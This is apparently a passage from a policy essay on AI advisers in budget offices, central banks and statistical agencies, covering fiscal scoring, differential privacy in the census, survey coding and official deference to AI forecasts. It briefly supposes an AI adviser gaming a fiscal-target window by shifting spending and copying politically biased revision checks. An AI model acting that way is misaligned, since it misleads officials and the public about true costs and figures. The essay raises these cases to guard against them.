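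A loyal adviser could exploit such conventions. If a minister asked for the childcare plan with the lowest official cost, the adviser might phase it in slowly, so that most of the spending fell after the window closed. Britain's main fiscal target applies to a single year, 2029–30, and the OBR expects the government to meet it with a margin of £15 billion. Moving spending into 2030–31 would widen that margin without reducing total spending. Human officials already know how to do this, but software could try thousands of variations overnight. A ministry should tell its adviser to report the cost in the years just after the window as well, and a budget office should ask for that figure.

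### Which effects count

By long-standing convention, CBO's cost estimates leave out the interest on the extra debt a bill would create. CBO would estimate the cost of a bill that added $100 billion a year to borrowing at $1 trillion over ten years, although with interest at 4 percent the bill would add about $1.2 trillion to the debt. CBO provides a separate estimate of the interest on request, but says the House and Senate Budget Committees would have to direct any change to the estimates used for enforcement.

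Estimators also leave out effects that they believe are real but can't measure well. The OBR judged that the Employment Rights Act 2025 would probably reduce what the British economy can produce, but it made no explicit adjustment because the size of the effect was too uncertain. Its forecast therefore treats the damage as zero, which on the OBR's own view is probably too favourable to the Act. Rough guesses carry a risk too, since an office that made them for some laws and not others would look partisan. An AI adviser could keep a list of every effect left out, with its likely direction, so that the office could see whether the omissions mostly favoured one kind of policy.

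Some omissions in budget estimates come from a shortage of staff. CBO told Congress that it had lacked the resources to include new uses for already approved drugs in its projections of drug development. If lower prices discourage research into those uses, leaving it out makes price limits look less harmful than they are. AI could help fill such gaps, but an office that started with the gaps that were easiest to fill with its software might accidentally make some policies look better or worse relative to others.

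CBO doesn't usually put a numerical range on a cost estimate, partly because the extra work would delay the estimate substantially. AI might shorten that delay, but it would help less with CBO's other reason, which is that data on the likelihood of different outcomes are scarcer than data on averages.

### One point of growth

The growth forecast can matter more than any of these conventions. Let *d* be government debt as a share of GDP, *i* the average interest rate on it and *g* the growth rate of *nominal* GDP, which includes inflation. The *primary balance*, *p*, is revenue minus all spending except interest, also as a share of GDP. Interest makes the debt grow, while growth in GDP makes it smaller by comparison, so next year's debt ratio is

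*d* × (1 + *i*) / (1 + *g*) − *p*

The ratio stays the same if

*p* = *d* × (*i* − *g*) / (1 + *g*)

With debt at 100 percent of GDP and both interest and growth at 4 percent, *p* is zero, so the government has to cover all its spending except interest from revenue. If the forecaster raises growth to 5 percent, *p* becomes −0.01 / 1.05, a deficit of about 0.95 percent of GDP. In a $30 trillion economy, that allows roughly $290 billion a year in tax cuts or new programmes while the debt ratio stays steady in the forecast. If the government runs that deficit and growth turns out to be 4 percent, debt reaches about 109.5 percent of GDP after ten years.

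These numbers are close to Britain's, where the OBR expects public debt to peak at around 97 percent of GDP. The formula also leaves out part of the effect, because faster productivity growth tends to raise tax revenue faster than spending. The OBR estimates that productivity growth half a point above its forecast could eventually cut annual borrowing by £50 billion, and growth half a point below could add £40 billion. Both figures are far larger than the £15 billion margin on the main target, though that target covers a narrower measure of the budget in a single year.

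Higher growth may bring higher interest rates. If firms borrow heavily to build data centres, they compete with the government for lenders' money. If *i* rises to 5 percent along with *g*, the extra room disappears. This would take years, since the government pays the new rate only as old bonds mature, and a minister could spend the apparent gain in the meantime. An adviser that raises the growth assumption should therefore state its assumption about interest rates.

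### Who should own the growth assumption

Forecasters disagree about how much growth AI will bring. Technology leaders have told Washington that it will produce a huge increase in tax revenue, but Riedl (2026) rejects this claim in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*. CBO's February 2026 outlook projected that AI would add only 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of *total factor productivity* (output from given amounts of labour and capital), according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. In the debt example, 0.1 points of growth would be worth about a tenth of the $290 billion.

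The OBR, by contrast, cut its forecast for trend productivity growth in November 2025 to 1 percent or less in every year to 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). A month earlier, *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025) had pointed out that the OBR had not significantly changed this judgement for eight years. In October 2026 the OBR left its medium-term forecast for total factor productivity growth unchanged and called the judgement highly uncertain.

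A single growth rate may be the wrong thing to argue about. The Center Square reports that former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf and two other economists modelled the federal budget under four AI scenarios, ranging from broad productivity gains to major, permanent job losses. Where governments tax wages more heavily than profits, GDP could grow quickly while revenue lagged. A budget office would then need to forecast who earns the income as well as how much there is.

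A person, not the AI adviser, should still choose the figure for the main forecast. Language models tend to overrate AI's prospects, as the tests on salaries suggested, and the companies that build them gain if governments expect an AI boom. In Britain, the three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee sign the forecast by name and take full responsibility for its judgements. In *Office for Budget Responsibility*, Livermore (2026), a Treasury minister, confirmed that the OBR is responsible for the forecasts and noted that the law requires it to explain its errors every year.

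A Treasury adviser should therefore use the OBR's growth rate in its main case. A minister who is more hopeful about AI may ask for a second case, which should be labelled as the minister's, not the model's. In both institutions the adviser can also report how much growth a plan needs. With debt at 100 percent of GDP and interest at 4 percent, a government planning a primary deficit of 0.5 percent of GDP needs nominal growth of about 4.5 percent to keep its debt ratio steady. People who disagree about AI can then judge for themselves whether that growth is likely.

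### What fiscal institutions do with AI now

Fiscal institutions mostly use AI for much lower-level tasks than choosing a growth rate. The clearest measured result comes from Brazil, where the National Treasury uses AI to classify government spending and has cut the time from 1,000 hours to 8, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. Those figures don't show whether the spending is classified correctly. South Korea's finance system, dBrain+, analyses economic and fiscal data in real time to detect risks, according to the OECD's *AI in public financial management*. The OECD says finance ministries have concentrated on prediction and made little use of AI that recommends actions.

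In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, proposed $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts with help from an AI tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The group built it to search documents and draft provisions that comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what may go into certain budget bills. A partisan tool is not improper if its owners are open about it, but CBO could not use one with the same instructions.

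Independent offices describe more cautious uses. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office limits AI to internal work such as summarising meetings and helping with documents and code, according to its *AI transparency statement*. One tool fills in a registration form using the PDFs in which members of parliament request costings, and staff check the form before submitting it. Staff must be able to explain and take responsibility for any advice they produce with AI.

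CBO set up an AI working group in April 2023 and now gives all its staff access to two commercial-grade platforms, which they use to write code and documentation and to summarise draft laws. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, CBO director Swagel said the agency had an initial set of rules for AI and was still developing more. In these accounts, neither CBO nor the Australian office gives figures for time saved or errors made.

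Swagel told senators in April 2026 that he hoped AI would help CBO get "deeper into the backlog" of requests, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026) reported that by the autumn the backlog had grown by 40 percent in six months, to 395 bills, even though CBO had completed more estimates than in the previous quarter. This doesn't show that the tools failed, since the backlog might have grown even faster without them. But the order in which CBO completes estimates matters, because a late one can hold up a bill. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin, 2026) cites lawmakers' complaints that slow estimates delayed the 2023 farm bill. If AI made simple bills much quicker to cost than complicated ones, CBO would have to take care not to complete them ahead of bills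 to which Congress had given higher priority.

Tests of current models on fiscal calculations are encouraging but narrow. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) compares models' answers with the output of PolicyEngine's own tax and benefit calculator, for 100 American households and 18 kinds of figure. At the end of September 2026, the best of 46 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, got 95.0 percent of the figures exactly right, at under 3 cents per household. An office that needs these figures could run the calculator instead. A costing also requires forecasting how millions of people will respond to a new law, which the benchmark doesn't test.

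Two members of Congress asked CBO whether it had considered an AI platform, trained on its data and models, that would give congressional offices informal cost estimates. CBO said it had not yet done so, and that it would need more engineers and safeguards for confidential data. Such a platform would save members a long wait. It would also let them reword a proposal in private until the estimate fell, and then quote the lowest figure as if it came from CBO. To prevent that, CBO could record every version a member tried and allow its name only on estimates that an analyst had checked.

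## Statistical agencies: accuracy, secrecy and timeliness

Rate-setters and budget forecasters both work from official statistics, and the agencies that produce them have conflicting duties of their own. They must publish accurate, prompt and relevant figures while keeping people's answers secret and staying independent of politicians. An exact count of the unemployed in a small village would be useful, but neighbours might work out from it who had lost a job. A jobs report published a year late could be very accurate but no help to a committee setting interest rates.

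### The duties in law

The international standard is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014). Under the first principle, as the Uganda Bureau of Statistics' *Principles of Official Statistics* reproduces it, agencies should produce impartial statistics that meet a test of "practical utility". Under the second, they should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, and under the sixth, they should keep data about individuals strictly confidential. The principles do not specify which duty takes priority when two conflict.

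American law doesn't settle this either. A provision summarised in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires each statistical agency to publish timely and relevant figures and to ensure that its work is confidential, accurate and objective. The Census Act also forbids any publication that would let someone identify the data a particular person or business supplied. An adviser that treated this as a ban on any leakage at all, as absolute as the ban on ECB lending to governments, would have to reject almost every useful table, because such tables nearly always reveal a little about the people in them.

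### How totals give people away

Suppose an agency reports that the three residents of a lane have an average age of 40 and a median age of 30, and that the oldest is 72. The ages must add up to 120, so the youngest resident is 18. The agency published no names, but anyone who lives nearby can work out which resident is which.

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) describes how an attacker can rebuild confidential records from published statistics. Each independent statistic is an equation, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for the records and match them to a file that has names. The US Census Bureau published more than 7.7 billion statistics from the 2010 census, about 25 for each of the 309 million people counted.

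Withholding the riskiest figures gives only limited protection. If an agency reports that three firms in a county employ 900 people in total, and that two of them employ 500 and 300, anyone can work out that the third employs 100, so the agency has to hide a second figure as well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) protects its county tables of jobs and pay this way. Researchers, one of them a BLS statistician, showed that an attacker could still recover the hidden figures with great precision by comparing tables over time.

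### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. The number ε (the Greek letter epsilon) sets the limit. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

A survey technique from 1965 shows how this works. Each respondent draws an envelope that contains either a sensitive question, such as whether they have evaded tax, or a harmless one to which half of all people would answer yes. The interviewer records the answer without knowing the question. If the two kinds of envelope are equally common, a tax evader says yes 75 percent of the time and anyone else 25 percent, a ratio of 3, which makes ε about 1.1. A single "yes" is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the agency can still estimate the share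 of evaders. If 30 percent of respondents say yes, the harmless question accounts for 25 points. The other 5 points come from the half of respondents who drew the tax question, so about 10 percent of people evade tax.

For a published count, an agency can add random noise from the *Laplace distribution*, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. A parameter *b* sets its spread, and its variance is 2*b*². One person can change a count by at most 1, and in that case *b* = 1/ε is enough noise to meet the limit. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore

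√(2*b*²) = √2 / ε

The table applies this to a village of 50 people and a city of 500,000. The last column shows how far a noisy count of the unemployed could raise the estimate of a neighbour who knows everything about the other residents and sees a 10 percent chance that one particular person is unemployed.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the village | Share of the city | Neighbour's 10% could rise to |
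|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 people | 28% | 0.003% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.4 people | 2.8% | 0.0003% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.14 people | 0.3% | 0.00003% | 99.96% |

At ε = 0.1, the village's published population would be wrong by more than 10 people about 37 percent of the time, and the village could lose a bus route or a grant as a result. Nobody would notice an error of that size in the city's total, but the same noise would spoil a count of the 50 Tamil speakers in one of its districts. Secrecy also matters most for small populations, because people in a village know enough about each other to fill in what a table leaves out.

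Some of the noise cancels when analysts add counts together. For 100 such villages, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 141 people out of 5,000, or 2.8 percent, compared with 28 percent for one village. But privacy losses add up across overlapping tables. Ten of them at ε = 0.1 use a total of 1, so an agency with a fixed *privacy-loss budget* can publish more tables only by making each one less accurate.

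### The budget for the 2020 census

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census. It added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress, but it did add noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts. According to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, the committee in charge of the privacy-loss budget, which determines how much noise is added, consisted only of senior career executives.

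The Bureau's early demonstration data used an ε of 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing units. After more than 600 test runs, the committee raised these to 10.3 and 1.9 for the next demonstration (Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget*, 2021). In June 2021 it settled on 17.14 and 2.47, for a total of 19.61, more than four times the original 4.5 (Census Bureau, *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*).

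People who used the data pressed the Bureau to raise it. They found significant distortions in small areas and in figures on race and ethnicity, according to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*. The Bureau responded with an accuracy target. In areas of at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the count at least 95 percent of the time. Alabama sued to stop the method but dropped the case, and states drew their districts from the noisy data.

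The final budget drew the opposite complaint. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had criticised earlier versions as inaccurate, told News Center Maine that the inventors of differential privacy would regard such a high ε as "pointless". The Bureau's acting director, Ron Jarmin, said the decisions struck the best balance between detail and privacy. Ruggles had a point about the formal guarantee, since an ε of 17.14 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 28 million, but that is the worst case across all the tables about people. The actual privacy loss, as Abowd and Schmutte note, depends on the data and on what else an attacker knows, so a weak guarantee doesn't prove that anyone could identify people from the 2020 tables.

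### Why the choice of ε is a social one

The rise in ε from 4.5 to 19.61 came from a decision about how accurate the figures had to be, and for whom, rather than from a mathematical discovery. Abowd and Schmutte argue that this kind of decision is a social choice. (John Abowd led the adoption of differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, so he was not a detached observer.) Computer science can show how much accuracy is available at each ε, but not which ε to choose. Everyone gets the same statistics and the same guarantee, so people can't each choose their own level of privacy. Somebody has to add up what privacy and accuracy are worth to the whole population, and stop increasing accuracy when the gain is no longer worth the loss of privacy.

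They illustrate this with federal money for disadvantaged pupils. Noise in the count of eligible children sends some of the money to the wrong school districts. For the harm from lost privacy they used $1,400, roughly what identity theft costs a victim. If η (eta) is the weight on privacy relative to accuracy, the best choice in their example is

ε = 2.52 / η^(1/3)

| Weight on privacy (η) | Best ε | Typical misallocation per pupil |
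|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.74 | 38 cents |
| 1 | 2.52 | 70 cents |
| About 16,000 | 0.1 | $18 |

Here η plays the same role as λ in a rate decision, and can likewise be inferred from a recommendation. Privacy advocates typically recommend an ε well below 1. Recommending 0.1 for the school data would amount to giving privacy 16,000 times the weight of accuracy, or to assuming that the harm is far greater than $1,400. The second assumption has some basis. Abowd and Schmutte recall that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the army small-area data that helped it intern Japanese Americans, and the average cost of identity theft doesn't measure that kind of harm.

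Abowd and Schmutte concede that there is virtually no evidence on what accurate public statistics are worth, and that much more is needed on what people would pay for privacy. An AI adviser that returned a single "optimal" ε would therefore be presenting a guess about how much people value accuracy and privacy as a technical result. It could instead show officials how several values of ε would affect the figures for a village, a minority group and a city, and how much protection each would give.

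The question of which officials should choose remains open. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) proposes that accountable policymakers decide how much risk is acceptable and that statisticians decide how to achieve it. It admits that the boundary is unclear, because the law also directs agencies to determine their own methods. Neither recent decision fits this division, since career executives made what was largely a value choice in 2021 and political leaders chose a method in 2026.

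### The ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce banned its Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their official statistics. Under the order, the preferred alternative is *coarsening*, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or by grouping ages. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort.

Coarsening a figure makes it less precise but still true, while adding noise makes it slightly false. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), carried by Michigan Public, reports the department's statement that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. This argument has some force, since few readers of a census table know what ε means. But coarsening also reduces accuracy. Rounding to the nearest 100 can change a village's published population by up to 50, over three times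 the standard deviation of the noise at ε = 0.1, though readers can see that the figure is rounded.

Critics expect the loss to fall on small places. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users warned that the Census Bureau might have to stop publishing data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. Abowd was "pretty sure" that most political mapmakers would find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The association's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. The Data Foundation takes no position on the ban, but it points out that moving away from noise shifts the trade-off between privacy and usable data without removing it.

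The order was meant to improve accuracy, but it also delayed the release of data. In August the Census Bureau (2026) said it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its main source of local data, because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested to the Secretary of Commerce. The Census Bureau (2026) later scheduled the release for 29 October. The order may also make the survey less relevant if small areas lose their tables.

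An adviser to the Bureau has to work within the order, even if its calculations support adding noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) also counts synthetic data as noise, so official releases can't contain records that an AI system has generated to resemble real ones. But by its own terms, the order does not override any statute. If a rounded table would still expose someone, the adviser should warn the director before publication. It could also calculate how many counties would lose each table under different rounding rules, so that officials better understand what they have chosen.

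### Turning answers into codes

Several agencies now use or test language models to code survey answers. A respondent might describe a job as "chef in the army", and the agency must file it under one of hundreds of official occupations. *Survey Assist*, from Britain's Office for National Statistics, uses a language model to ask follow-up questions when an answer is too vague to code. *SOCbot* (2026) codes job titles within the survey software, whereas agencies usually code them after the interview.

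Rossow et al. (2025) tested a language model on Zambia's labour force survey, where interviewers in the field assign four-digit codes for occupation and industry. A search first narrows the list of possible codes, and the model then picks one using a few examples and the official codebooks. They report that the model substantially outperforms the interviewers. Australia's public service runs a shared coding tool, which 14 organisations were using by September 2025. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*, these organisations report more automatic coding and less clerical work, but a tool could achieve both while assigning the wrong codes.

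Even a measured error rate can mislead if it is an average across all occupations. Suppose a survey includes 1,000 nurses and 20,000 care workers, and a model codes 100 of the nurses as care workers and 600 of the care workers as nurses. The model is right about 97 percent of the time, but its coding produces a count of 1,500 nurses, 50 percent too many. A health ministry that relied on that count could miss a shortage of nurses.

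A single model can also repeat the same mistake in every interview. One remedy is to restrict the model to the official list of codes. According to slides from the National Academies, this stops a classifier from inventing codes, but the system can struggle with new occupations. It might file a new kind of job under an old heading for years, just when economists most want to track its growth. An agency should have experts recode a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and publish the error rate for each occupation. It should also run the old and new versions side by side whenever the model changes, as with an index of business sentiment.

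### Answering the public

People can also now get official figures by asking a language model. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026), a conference abstract about a commercial tool, warns that the models may draw on unverified sources, lose the context of a statistic and make numerical errors. An agency can reduce these risks by having the model look up the published figure and give its date, definition and whether it is provisional.

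Connecting a chatbot to the confidential records would be much riskier. Someone could ask how many people in a village are unemployed, ask again leaving out one address, and subtract to find how many people at that address are unemployed. Abowd and Schmutte suggest query systems that add noise to each answer and can give each user a privacy budget. An American agency covered by the order's ban would probably have to limit a public chatbot to tables it has already published.

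### Flagging a figure or replacing it

Agencies also have to deal with survey answers that look wrong or never arrive. An adviser that flags a doubtful figure instead of replacing it leaves the decision to a statistician, who can phone the firm that reported it.

The difference matters most when something unusual is happening. Suppose 200 firms with 100 workers each report to a survey. In an ordinary month, each firm loses one worker. This month 180 firms each lose one worker, but the other 20 each lose half their staff. Employment has fallen by 1,180 out of 20,000, or 5.9 percent. A program trained on ordinary months might treat the 20 reports as typing errors and replace each with the usual loss of one worker. The agency would then publish a fall of only 1 percent, hiding the start of a recession.

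Replacement is sometimes reasonable. Statisticians have to fill some gaps before a deadline, and a careful estimate is usually better than treating a missing firm as if it had closed. But a program that fills every gap with its best guess makes the data look more regular than the economy is. The program should keep the original answer beside the replacement, record the reason for the change, and show the statistician how much the headline figure depends on replaced values. In the example, it would show that 20 replacements had reduced the estimated fall in employment from 5.9 to 1 percent. A statistician should check some of those replacements by phone before approving the figure.

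### Revisions under political pressure

Phoning firms takes time, so agencies often publish a first estimate and revise it later. Suppose firms with 60 percent of all jobs reply in time for the first estimate and report growth of 0.1 percent. Firms with the other 40 percent reply late because business is bad, and their employment has shrunk by 0.1 percent. In an economy with 160 million jobs, the first estimate is a gain of 160,000 if the agency assumes that the late firms grew at the same rate as the others. The final estimate is 32,000, a revision of 128,000 even though nobody made a mistake.

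On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner, and said he believed that figures in that day's jobs report were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The jobs report showed slow job growth and very large downward revisions. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that Trump accused her of manipulation without evidence.

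An AI adviser at the agency could have put the revision in proportion. Say that honest revisions this large occur in 5 percent of months, that manipulation occurs in one month in 1,000, and that manipulation would produce such a revision half the time. The chance of manipulation, given the revision, is then

0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.05)

or about 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone who already distrusted the agency would start with a higher one. Better evidence would come from the agency's records. The adviser could recalculate the figure from the firms' replies, separate the effect of late replies from that of seasonal adjustments and corrections, and check whether anyone had departed from the usual procedure. If it found that someone had, it should report that just as plainly.

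Pressure could do more lasting damage by changing which figures staff check. An agency might make 100 upward and 100 downward revisions, with 10 in each group exaggerated by mistake. If staff who fear another dismissal recheck only the downward ones, they will correct 10 errors and miss the 10 that make employment look better than it was. Each correction is justified, but together they bias the record upwards. An AI adviser that had learned from these staff which revisions to recheck would copy the pattern.

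The agency can test for this by giving the adviser the same revision with the sign reversed, and then both versions again with a note that the president is angry. The checks it recommends, the wording of its explanation and the release date should be the same for all four versions. The test is worth running because simulated rate-setters shifted towards a president's demand.

Complaints about revisions can still contain a fair point. Some users might prefer a later first estimate with smaller revisions, while others need an early one. Like the choice of ε, this balance is a value judgement. Officials could openly change it for all future reports, and the adviser could show how much accuracy each extra week would add. But it would be improper to use such a change to delay a report whose contents officials already knew. At the BLS, such proposals now go to Brett Matsumoto, a career economist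 who joined the bureau in 2015 and whom the Senate confirmed as commissioner in August 2026.

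## When officials should defer to advice they cannot inspect

A statistician who doubts a figure can check it with the firm that reported it, but a rate-setter who doubts an AI adviser's inflation forecast has to vote a year or two before the data that would settle the matter come out. The rate-setter also cannot follow how the adviser reached its forecast, because a language model's answer comes from billions of small calculations that nobody can read as an argument. Even so, in a Penta Group survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

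### Reliance, deference and bias

Officials *rely* on advice to the extent that it changes their decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends measuring reliance in numerical estimates by the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If a committee member plans to leave the policy rate alone, sees a recommendation to raise it by 50 basis points and then votes to raise it by 25, the weight of advice is 0.5.

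That number doesn't show why the member moved. *Deference* means accepting the recommendation because of its source, without judging the reasons. *Automation bias* means following it even though other evidence, such as a wave of layoffs in the member's own district, shows that it is wrong. *Anchoring* means staying close to whichever number came first. A member who saw the adviser's figure before thinking about the question would stay near 50, while one who had already settled on no change would stay near zero. *Selective adherence* means following advice only when it fits one's existing views. A hawk who accepts every recommended rise and finds fault with every recommended cut may look sceptical of AI while using it mainly to support views they already hold.

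Deference is the only one of these that can be a sensible policy. People defer to pharmacists and bridge engineers every day, usually without being able to check their work.

### The argument for deference

The case for deferring to an AI adviser runs as follows:

1. The adviser's judgements are more accurate than the officials' own.
2. Officials who overrule a more accurate adviser make their decisions less accurate.
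3. Officials should do whatever is likely to serve their mandate best.
4. So they should defer to the adviser, even if they can't inspect its reasoning.

The second premise has more force than it may seem to. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the adviser is right 80 percent of the time and officials are right 70 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is the one who is right is

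0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7)

or about 63 percent. Officials who went with their own view in every disagreement would be wrong in most of them. To gain by overruling the adviser, they have to pick out the cases where it is likely to be wrong, and being clever and well informed in general doesn't give them that ability.

### A good record from calm years

Evidence for the first premise is growing. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast the results of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, from the studies' preregistered plans. The results came out after the models' training data ended. Across 862 forecasts, the median error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average effect in the other papers. The models' stated ranges contained the true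 result about as often as they should have.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provides similar evidence from forecasts of world events. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, has disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions with known answers so far are mostly short-term. The second objection matters more to a central bank, because it sets rates with inflation two years ahead in mind.

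A good average can also hide rare, large failures. In Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra's mean error was nearly twice its median error, and a few papers on which the forecasts went badly wrong drove the average squared error. For a central bank, the equivalent of those papers would be a crisis. Suppose that one meeting in 20 takes place in a crisis, and that the adviser and the officials have these chances of being right:

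| | In a normal meeting | In a crisis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 95% | 40% | 92% |
| Officials | 85% | 60% | 84% |

The overall record favours the adviser. Now count a mistake in a normal meeting as 1 unit of harm and a mistake in a crisis as *C* units. The expected harm per meeting is

adviser: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 × *C* = 0.0475 + 0.03*C*

officials: 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.4 × *C* = 0.1425 + 0.02*C*

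and deferring to the adviser does more harm once *C* is above 9.5. A botched response to a banking panic could easily be ten times as harmful as a quarter-point error in a quiet year.

The committee would also struggle to discover that the adviser was weak in crises. A perfect record over three crises would prove little, because an adviser that fails in 63 percent of crises would still get three in a row right about 5 percent of the time. Testing the adviser on past crises doesn't solve the problem, since a language model's training data may include how they ended.

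A longer record helps only if it includes turbulent years. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) studied why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021. It found that methods that drew on earlier history did better than methods anchored to the Great Moderation, the decades of calm that began in the mid-1980s. A committee that judged its adviser on those decades would have had plenty of data but very little warning that the adviser might miss the 2021 inflation.

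### Trade-offs and private knowledge

These records don't cover λ, the weight on employment, which no later data can prove right or wrong. In the earlier worked example, a member who simply accepted a recommended rise of 1.2 points would also be accepting the λ of 0.5 behind it. Officials can therefore defer to the forecast but not to the whole recommendation. An AI system might become wiser than any central banker about how to balance jobs against prices, but the law would still give that choice to the committee.

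Officials may also know things that the adviser doesn't. A governor may have heard in confidence that a large bank is close to failing, or may know how the committee is likely to vote next month. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of such knowledge in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it.

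People tend to see too many cases as exceptions that justify overruling the adviser. If the adviser is right 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour, so an official should overrule it only on evidence that is more than four times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. A confidential report that a bank is failing might meet that threshold, but a conversation with one worried retailer almost certainly wouldn't.

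A member with private information should usually first give it to the adviser, if secrecy rules allow, and see whether the forecast changes. If the information can't be shared, or is only a hunch, the member can write down the reason for overruling the adviser before the outcome is known. After a few years, the bank could check whether overruling the adviser had improved its forecasts.

To weigh advice, a committee member needs to know how strong it is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people an AI system's verbal opinion on whether someone in a picture was over 21. It concludes that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength, and that the advice may reinforce what they already believed. A hawk and a dove can each interpret "Inflation will probably fall" to suit their existing views, which is another reason for the adviser to give a numerical probability.

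The third premise also needs a qualification. A committee that always deferred would stop producing independent forecasts, so it would lose the evidence that could show the adviser was getting worse. Its staff would also get out of practice. Serving the mandate over many years may therefore justify some work that does not make the next decision more accurate.

### Experiments on officials and experts

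Some of the earliest evidence on civil servants is reassuring about automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. People were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. In a second experiment, participants showed selective adherence, following the prediction more readily when it was unfavourable and the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faced negative stereotypes. Whether the source was an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

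The results of later studies depend heavily on who takes part. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets were better at trusting the algorithm as much as it deserved than members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets had received some training in using AI, but they also differed from the public in other ways, so the training may not explain the result.

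*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary government office. In it, 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations were given 45 difficult questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49 percent right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53 to 100 percent. The most accurate chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points.

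The benefit depended on how much the caseworkers already knew. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 percent, while a wrong one lowered it to 13 percent, so a chatbot would only have to be right about one time in six to help. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one cut accuracy by roughly two-thirds, so a chatbot would have to be right more than four times in five. The figures for easy questions come from only four questions, but the pattern makes sense, since people who would otherwise be guessing have more to gain from advice and less to lose than people who would have been right without it.

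The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and caseworkers reported following it about 70 percent of the time. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly, because they often rejected the suggestions.

Physicians in one experiment became more accurate after seeing an AI system's advice, but on average they would have done better still by adopting every answer it gave. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, saw the system's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Going by the study's counts, the AI system alone was right in 87.5 percent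 of these cases.

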